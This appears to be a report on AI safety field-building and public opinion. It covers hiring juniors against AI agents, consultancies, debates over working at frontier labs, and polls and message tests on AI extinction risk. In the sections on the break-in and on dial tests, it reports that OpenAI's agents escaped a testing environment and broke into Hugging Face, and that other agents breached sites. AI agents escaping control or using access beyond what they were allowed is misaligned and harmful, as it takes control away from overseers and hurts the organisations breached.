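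By October 2026 the change was well under way. Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, according to a list of criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin that Zvi Mowshowitz cites in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic won't necessarily need 26% fewer people, since it may run more experiments and the remaining tasks may take more of everyone's time. But agents that can lead a quarter of the work at a frontier company can presumably do much of what a new fellow does.

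AI agents change what a mentor gains by hiring a junior researcher. For example, a mentor with ten spare hours a week could oversee five experiments if a junior researcher needs two hours of guidance on each, or ten experiments without hiring anyone if an AI agent needs one hour of checking on each. The junior researcher is then worth hiring only if they can do some of the checking or think of better experiments. Those skills depend on research taste, which the interviewees considered perhaps the most important skill and the most difficult to teach.

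If organisations hire fewer juniors, they will have fewer supervisors later. How much this matters depends on how soon AI can do the supervisors' work too. If someone needs five years to become a good supervisor and AI takes over most research in three, the training will come too late to be useful in that role. If that takes 15 years, the field will badly need the people it didn't train. AI may also shorten the training, though Kairos attributes its best students becoming useful sooner mainly to a greater sense of urgency.

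Kairos and Constellation see automation as another reason to train generalists, because AI may take over safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. People would still have to persuade officials and run organisations. That seems right for the next few years, but administrative work could be automated too, since an agent that can lead an experiment can also handle much of a fellowship's paperwork.

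### Hiring consulting firms

Another way to get more technical work done is to buy it from people who already have managers. With funding from Coefficient Giving, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues looked for machine-learning researchers in consulting firms (*How much technical talent is there?*, 2026). They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning services, which together employed about 3.27 million people. From LinkedIn profiles, they estimated that 1,121 of these employees had strong machine-learning research skills (80% confidence interval: 252 to 3,165).

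About four-fifths of the estimated researchers worked at just 81 of the firms. In 126 firms the team found none.

The total is less reliable than the number of profiles might suggest. In tests, a positive result from the team's method was about 11 times as likely for a real machine-learning researcher as for anyone else. But if only one employee in 2,900 is such a researcher, a person with a positive result has about a 1 in 270 chance of being one. The estimate for a giant firm therefore depends heavily on what the team assumed beforehand. The method found nine researchers at Anthropic, which then had about 2,000 staff. The team attributes this low count to missing data and to assumptions designed for consultancies.

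A practical test gave more direct evidence. The team contacted 97 companies, including some that weren't on its list of consultancies. Twenty applied, and eight did a three-day trial in July and August 2025, extending a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The team recommended the three that scored above 90% and conditionally recommended two more. The firms charged $45 to $350 an hour, or $90,000 to $700,000 for a 2,000-hour year.

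Schons and colleagues gave the same task to agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and all failed, scoring 30 to 40%. They concluded that consultancies could do useful work that AI couldn't. Those models are more than a year old, so the comparison is out of date. A funder thinking of hiring a consultancy should first try the task on a current model.

Even the best firms wanted an outside expert, such as a senior alignment researcher, to choose the goal and direct the research. Using consultancies therefore doesn't end the shortage of senior people, but it may take less of their time, because one researcher could direct a whole team while the firm handled hiring, management and training.

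### Whether to work at a frontier company

Frontier companies compete for the same senior people, and they can offer high pay and access to the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio asked them to refuse in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter that Transformer published in October 2026. Bengio helped invent the methods behind today's AI and says that for years he played down its dangers so he could keep doing work he loved. He acknowledges that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He also rejects the claim that a company must reach self-improving AI first because its rivals would misuse it.

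Bengio is also recruiting. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. His letter invites people to join a competing project as well as to leave their jobs, though that doesn't make him wrong.

Critics of these jobs also worry that respected safety researchers help a company recruit other staff. Fortune (2024) took Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic as a sign that a reputation for safety could become an important advantage in the competition for talent. Some of the people it attracts will work on making models more capable. The importance of reputation to recruitment also gives employees some power. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their staff will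 decide they are "the bad guys" and leave.

Joe Carlsmith has given the most careful defence of joining a frontier AI company. He left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, almost a year before Bengio's letter, to help design the document that sets out Claude's character. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world overall, because a frontier company can do things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in testing for danger or sharing credible evidence of it. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, but he doesn't think his choice depends on it, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall.

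Carlsmith also answers the argument that safety-minded people should concentrate on restraining AI development from outside. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but says a pause mostly buys time to learn how to make AI safe, and somebody has to do that research. Some of it requires access to a frontier company. MATS Research's interviewees said that nobody outside one can study how to build a safety method into a commercial model without making the model worse at other things. This is probably the strongest practical argument for staying at such a company, though it applies to only some of the jobs there.

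Carlsmith has a weaker answer to the charge that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. He accepts that this is a real drawback, but he joined because he thought his project was better done there. He and the company agreed that he would need approval only for writing about his work there, and he said he would have a strong reason to leave if he ended up writing less than he wanted to. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to quit or see his shares lose value. That has become a harder test since Anthropic's stock-market flotation, which made many employees millionaires and some billionaires, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

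Others who stay are no more reassured than Bengio. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who are terrified of what they are building. They believe they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop.

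Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, makes a similar argument about the whole company. He says several of its rivals don't believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious people. For an individual employee, staying achieves little if their replacement would be equally good and equally worried about the risks. A worse replacement would make staying more useful, but it would also mean that a threat to leave put more pressure on the company.

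Scott Alexander, who is outside the companies, defends employees' staying at them in *Against SURA* (2026). He would prefer a global pause but thinks the field needs a plan in case there isn't one. In that plan, the leading companies that take the danger seriously would stop together shortly before superintelligence and use whatever lead they had for alignment research. They could do this only if they still had good alignment teams. If all the worried employees had resigned, there might still be no global pause, and the companies would reach the critical moment without them.

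Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a complete exodus would damage this fallback, but doubts that a few more resignations would. He thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm make a pause more likely, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would build the dangerous thing anyway. He and Alexander disagree more about the effect of one more resignation, which nobody has measured, than about the ideal outcome. Alexander's plan also assumes that executives will listen to their safety teams when it matters most, and recent events at OpenAI are not encouraging. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, in October the lead author of OpenAI's safety reports quit over the company's culture, and the company fired three safety researchers.

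Employees could also stay and organise. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that in the United States two workers who act together over working conditions have some legal protection, even without forming a union. They could demand outside evaluators or protection for whistleblowers. Staff at two companies could even agree that neither group will build a risky kind of model, so that neither company can use the other as an excuse, though according to the post this might be on the edge of legality. Employees' main protection is that top researchers are so hard to replace, but the post says AI could start to make them obsolete as soon as 2027.

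Staying at an AI company makes the most sense for people whose safety research needs internal access and who remain free to criticise their employer, and the least for those whose main effect is to make the next model more capable, whatever they think about risk. For experienced researchers in between, the shortage of supervisors elsewhere is a good reason to consider leaving. Their leaving would add less supervision than it first appears, because many company researchers already mentor MATS fellows, though only in the time left over from their main jobs.

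Benton left Anthropic for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems, because he thinks the public won't support restraint unless it can see what the companies are doing. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026). Engels's colleague Bilal Chughtai also resigned and plans to help more people work on catastrophic risks from AI.

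## How public concern has risen and what raised it

Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. AP-NORC is a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

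To show that public concern about AI has risen, pollsters need to have asked the same question in the same words more than once, and such repeated questions are rare. A single poll can't show a rise, even if it finds a high level of concern.

### The questions pollsters have repeated

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) has the best data on how public concern has changed over time. It gives the percentage of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

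| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Almost all of the national rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when concern rose by about the same amount in both parties. The national figure has hardly changed since, because concern has risen by ten points among Democrats and fallen by ten among Republicans. Concern has changed most among liberal Democrats, rising from 45% in 2023 to 63%.

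Fear of extinction has split along similar lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were worried, but only 44% of conservatives. Worry probably did not rise steadily. In a YouGov survey from late 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of all adults were worried, which was lower than the share of either liberals or conservatives the year before. YouGov (2025) then found that the share had been rising again since March of that year.

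YouGov surveys people who have signed up to its panel. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaves out all such polls because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% with a randomly recruited panel. This is a good reason to distrust the level of YouGov's figures but a weaker reason to distrust the trend, since a bias that stays the same from year to year mostly cancels out.

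Another repeated question, also from Quinnipiac, suggests a second rise during 2025. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Pew's series barely moved over roughly the same period, perhaps because people who went from mildly uneasy to seriously worried were already answering "more concerned than excited".

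Roser compares five surveys with random samples, and in all five more Americans are negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap depends on which answers respondents can choose. In Pew's survey, 37% chose "equally concerned and excited", 52% were negative and 9% were positive. Quinnipiac's March survey had no middle answer, and 55% were negative and 34% positive. Three of the five surveys, including these two, ended before July 2026, so most Americans who had a positive or negative view of AI were already negative before the summer's incidents.

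Concern also varies between countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that Gallup found more fear for the future in wealthy countries with many daily AI users, a pattern it called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

### How much the wording matters

In 2026, the share of Americans who seemed to fear extinction from AI ranged from 27% to 73%, depending on the question. The low figure comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), which reports a poll for the magazine The Argument. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a poll for Politico that let people choose between several levels of risk. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post.

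| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Politico, September | At least a significant risk | 37% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, May to June | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

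These results are consistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would deny that extinction is likely, but might well be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Questions that set similar thresholds get similar answers, as with the 37% who see at least a significant risk and the 33% who see a high one.

Small differences in wording can affect poll results. In March 2026, YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race. Since AI is a technology, the share worried about AI alone should have been no higher. Quinnipiac's 73% came six months later and from a different kind of sample, but its use of "could potentially threaten" instead of "will cause" probably explains much of the difference.

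Support for slowing or stopping AI also depends on the options a poll offers. Politico asked whether to pause AI development or continue it, and 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered more options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A campaigner could truthfully report the Quinnipiac result as 77% support for "slowing or stopping" or as 30% support for stopping.

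All this makes it hard to compare today's figures with the best-known one from 2023. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. That question was about what governments and others should prioritise, while Quinnipiac's was about worry, and a person who fears AI may still rank it well below nuclear war. The gap between 59% and Quinnipiac's 73% therefore can't be read as a 14-point rise in concern.

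Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers, and 36% of those who disagreed with the statement said other problems mattered more, often climate change. Another 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it wasn't a threat yet. One respondent had written a paper about the dangers of AI in 1984 and was still waiting for them to appear 39 years later. Another couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. The last three years are most likely to have changed the minds of people who thought AI was too primitive to worry about.

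### Worried, but about other things first

Many people worry about AI but rank other issues higher. Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. In total, 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

About 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI highly, compared with about 5% of everyone else, so voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely to treat it as a leading political issue. Some of those who expected extinction but didn't rank AI highly may have picked "likely" without much thought. Others may believe it but think voting can't help.

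AI was not a high priority in Europe either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

A poll question doesn't measure salience if people can call every issue important, because their answers don't show what they would give up for any of them. AP-NORC found that about 80% of Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about the environment and the economy.

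Jain's poll came before the break-in at Hugging Face and the resignations at Anthropic, so AI may rank higher now. It became a bigger subject in the November midterm elections, though much of the argument was about data centres. In October, 66% of Americans opposed building more of them, and 72% opposed one in their own community. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named lost jobs. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centres and fear of extinction are separate movements of opinion that happen to have the same target. If so, a politician can satisfy opponents of data centres by blocking one, without addressing the fear of extinction.

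### The open letters and the book

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. The Center for AI Safety published its statement in May. Both appeals were prominent and came out while Pew's figure was rising by 14 points, so they might have caused some of the increase.

ChatGPT is a more likely main cause. Millions of people tried it or read about it in the months after its release in November 2022, which fits the roughly equal rise in concern among Republicans and Democrats. Search data also suggest that the letter and the statement were not the main cause. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news stories about a teenager's suicide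 following long conversations with a chatbot.

The search data have limits. Search charts usually show interest relative to the highest point, so one large spike makes every other rise look small. People can also hear about a statement on television, become worried, and never search for it. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, and this may have influenced their choice of search terms. Still, if the 2023 appeals had started a large public movement, some trace of it should have appeared in the search data.

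In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A month later, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Pew surveyed Americans in June 2025 and June 2026, and concern rose from 50% to 52%, a change that could easily be chance.

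The book and the statement also both came out during Quinnipiac's 11-point rise, but so much else happened between April 2025 and March 2026 that the rise is poor evidence that either one increased concern. Quinnipiac's question was about daily life, while a reader convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares would worry more about the end of the world. On YouGov's extinction question, worry was already rising before the book came out.

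National polls are too imprecise to detect the effect of most campaigns, though. AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points, so a change of up to about four points between two such polls, equivalent to more than 10 million American adults, could be chance. A book that convinced a million readers would move the national figure by less than half a point. The polls rule out a very large effect on general concern, but they can't distinguish a moderately successful campaign from one that had no effect.

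### Using AI and fearing for jobs

AI became an ordinary part of many people's lives during 2025. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April to 21% in November, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. Use at work grew at a similar rate.

The evidence is mixed on whether contact with AI makes people worry about it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews earlier studies and finds that people with more experience or knowledge of AI usually have a better opinion of it, though this may be because people who like AI are the ones who use it. The pattern seems to reverse for worry about extinction. In the late-2024 YouGov survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about it ending the human race, compared with 36% overall.

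Many people seem to find AI useful themselves but fear its effects on society. In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but 57% said it was bad for society. If unpleasant personal experience were the main source of concern, we would expect people to rate AI's effects on themselves at least as negatively as its effects on society.

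Worry about jobs is a better explanation for the rise in concern. According to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026), the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share who fear for their own job rose from 21% to 30%. The share answering "more harm than good" rose in the same Quinnipiac polls. Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise, from 73% to 79%, but a 13-point rise among adults under 30, many of whom are looking for their first jobs.

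Even views on AI and job losses depend on party more than one would expect. Pew found that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Democrats who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 68%. Democrats may be more likely to do the office work that AI threatens, but layoffs affect Republicans too, and politics is probably part of the explanation. President Trump opposes slowing AI down and has called warnings about it a "hoax", and two-thirds of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI. Because the president and the AI companies appear to be on the same side, some Democrats may have become warier of AI and some Republicans more relaxed about it.

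### The break-in and the resignations

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. The incident was a small example of AI systems escaping human control, which sceptics had for years dismissed as science fiction. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that agents from several large technology companies breached the sites of businesses, research institutions and government agencies around that time. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

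Opinion changed little after the incident on the questions with earlier figures, even though the incident was well suited to changing minds. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, slightly fewer than in March. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast, almost the same as the 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from a February survey. YouGov (2026) had found 71% in May.

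The AP-NORC and Pew polls are only roughly comparable. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. If Pew's undecided respondents had split like the rest, its figure would have been 75%. More of them would probably have said the pace was about right, but it is still hard to infer an increase after July from these numbers.

Other evidence hints at an effect. In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the highest share for any danger in the poll. The break-in also helped bring applicants to SPAR, but applicants may be much more responsive to such news than the public, who could easily have taken it for another hacking story. In September, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

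Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was a different kind of news because the story was entirely about the warning of extinction. Other current and former employees also spoke up. According to The Blaze, this led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to publish a post in favour of slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also backed pacing AI development. Politico, CBS News, YouGov, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac all ran or released polls on AI between 13 and 30 September, a sign of how much attention this attracted.

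YouGov's results suggest that the warnings had some effect. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the warnings. The finding that 61% of liberals fear for humanity also dates from that month. But the earlier figure it is compared with is from 2023, so we can't tell how much of the change came from that week's headlines and how much from the three years before.

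Politico polled people in six countries from 13 to 15 September, during the news coverage. In each country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Opinions given in such a week may fade, as they seem to have done after 2023. The October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos gives some reason to think these lasted at least a month, since a third of Americans still saw a high risk of extinction.

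### How much credit campaigners can take

Campaigners probably account for only a small part of the rise in the number of people who are uneasy about AI. The largest measured rise followed the release of ChatGPT, and the next came as people began to fear for their jobs. Much of the change since 2023 follows party lines, a division the open letters did not cause. No poll shows a clear jump that only a letter, a statement or a book could explain.

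Campaigners can more plausibly claim to have shaped what people fear. Without two decades of argument about losing control of AI, journalists might have covered the Hugging Face break-in as an ordinary security failure, and pollsters might never have asked about extinction. But the idea was in popular culture long before the letters, which weakens this claim somewhat. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up *Terminator* when discussing human control, though his main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job.

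The resignations don't fit neatly under campaigning or events. Coxon was trying to persuade people, but the public listened because he had worked at Anthropic, and a campaign group could not have achieved that by buying advertisements. People worried about AI had been taking jobs at frontier companies for years, often with encouragement from the field's recruiters, and some of them could now describe what they had seen. If the warnings of September 2026 did change public opinion, field-building deserves part of the credit, although hardly anyone weighing the costs and benefits of a fellowship would have counted a future resignation as a benefit.

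## Which messages persuade people

Researchers can measure how well messages persuade people by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups and then asking everyone the same questions. An experiment like this can separate the effect of one campaign from everything else in the news, which an opinion poll can't do. Few tests of AI-risk messages are designed this way. Some only ask people which message they prefer, which is much easier to find out than whether the message changed their minds.

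### Jobs and children against extinction

The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI risk, worked with the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State on the most direct comparison of themes. To learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

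The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. For example, if ten people each see the same four messages once, each message appears ten times, so the divisor is ten.

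| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) ÷ 10 = +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) ÷ 10 = +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) ÷ 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) ÷ 10 = −0.4 |

Unlike an ordinary rating scale, this method doesn't let people call everything important. In the real survey, messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did very well, scoring about equally. Messages about weapons did modestly well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

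But the scores are only relative. If all ten people in the example would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages, the scores would be the same as if none of them would. Someone who picks the jobs message may already have been worried about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure beliefs before and after, or count signatures.

The researchers' own focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme. People cared a lot about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. An average can also hide a committed minority. In the invented example, one person found extinction the most compelling message, and a protest group might need only people like that.

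*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a British study that seems to have come closer to measuring action. In this preregistered experiment, 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. The article also cites the turnout of about 300 people at PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, and the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. That comparison is weak, because signing a petition takes far less effort than marching. But extinction came last in two studies that used different methods in different countries, so it is probably a poor opening for a general audience.

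Political consultants have tested far more material. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines experiments run between January 2025 and March 2026 on more than 1,000 short videos. Videos that attacked corporations and billionaires over AI and promised to protect workers raised support for Democrats more than videos on any other topic. These experiments measured a change in opinion, which a forced choice between messages does not. But the opinion was support for Democrats, which a video can raise without making anyone more worried about AI.

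### Compelling messages that change few minds

In an informal series of polls, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. Each then read one of 11 arguments, rated how compelling it was, and made a second estimate. One argument, a decoy, said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. They may well have thought it was a good argument about music. This is a problem for any test that asks which message is most compelling, because people can admire an argument without becoming more worried.

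Most people's estimates didn't change. In the largest of these polls, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 points.

Counterarguments seemed to reverse the effect. In the rounds that listed objections under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change theirs. Those rounds were small, and participants weren't randomly assigned to see the objections, so other differences may have contributed. Still, most people who hear a campaign's message will eventually hear the other side, so a test that shows them only one side probably overstates how persuasive the message will be.

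In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson got a much more encouraging result with a less demanding question. One hundred Americans, 20 of them Wilson's friends and family, each read one of four short texts about AI risk in a survey that took about three minutes. Asked whether the reading had affected their concern about catastrophic risks, 79% said they were more concerned, and 81% said they were now more supportive of regulation.

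In Wilson's study, a story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, at 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, while the other texts scored between 1.24 and 1.52. With about 25 readers per text, that gap could easily be chance. Wilson concluded that public opinion is easy to influence, but the study had no record of what participants thought beforehand and no comparison group that read something unrelated. People who have just read a warning may also feel they ought to say it worked.

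A better test is to ask people the same question before and after they read. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 97 Americans, who read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. One excerpt compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society afterwards. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't.

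The reading made people gloomier about AI, but its effects on more specific views were less clear. Readers became less confident that testing could make AI safe, but the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, so some of the drop may come from the wording. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people became more worried about losing control of AI, the danger that most worries the AI safety field, and it suggested little or no change in their views about AI replacing workers.

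Hou and colleagues also had 718 people read neutral articles about AI, only some of which described it in human terms (for example, how models "think"). The wording made little or no difference. What a text says about AI probably matters more than whether it makes AI sound human. These 718 people would have been a natural comparison group for the readers of the alarming articles, but the researchers compared those readers only with their own earlier answers. Everyone answered straight after reading, so the results don't show whether any change lasted.

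### Company leaders and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that not everyone is persuaded by the fact that the people building AI have said it could be catastrophic, which many campaigners rely on. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message to show which parts they like. Engagious ran two rounds, in late July and in August, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

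The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, catastrophic risk had sounded speculative in the first round and now seemed plausible.

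Engagious doesn't report scores or how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced a claim that AI is making people dumber, which AI users didn't think was true of themselves, with a claim that AI is dehumanising. It also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. The incident may have made most of the difference, but only an experiment that changed one thing at a time could confirm this.

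The result is still useful because it may explain why national opinion changed so little after the break-in. If most people hadn't heard about the break-in, it could be very persuasive to those who had it explained to them and still barely affect the polls. In that case, campaigners could persuade more people by explaining incidents that journalists have already reported.

The argument from expert opinion also did badly in the informal polls with the music decoy, ranking last of the 11 arguments. This was apparently because participants learned that experts put the risk at around 5%. The average participant had started at 24%, so many people had good reason to lower their estimates.

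Researchers can separate a message from its messenger by hiding who said it. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and included anonymous quotations from public figures. The survey was for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against letting the federal government override state AI laws. Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to use moral judgment won 60% agreement. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man" got 44%, and the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral duty got 32%, with 31% against. Few people would object to developers using moral judgment, though, so the Pope's lead doesn't show that his words would change anyone's view of AI.

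### Newcomers and experts

In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes before taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' estimates, before and after the event, of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continue largely unimpeded.

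Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 chose the same range. People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most.

| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
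| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments. The changes for the 10 self-described experts mean little, since only two of them moved.

The audience was very unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement about extinction, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Of the 129 people who answered beforehand, 40 didn't answer afterwards, and some of them may have left unimpressed. If none of the 40 had changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

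The study also had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. Still, the rise in estimates after an event with plenty of counterarguments is encouraging for him. One explanation is that he could answer the counterarguments, whereas readers in the informal polls had only a printed list of objections.

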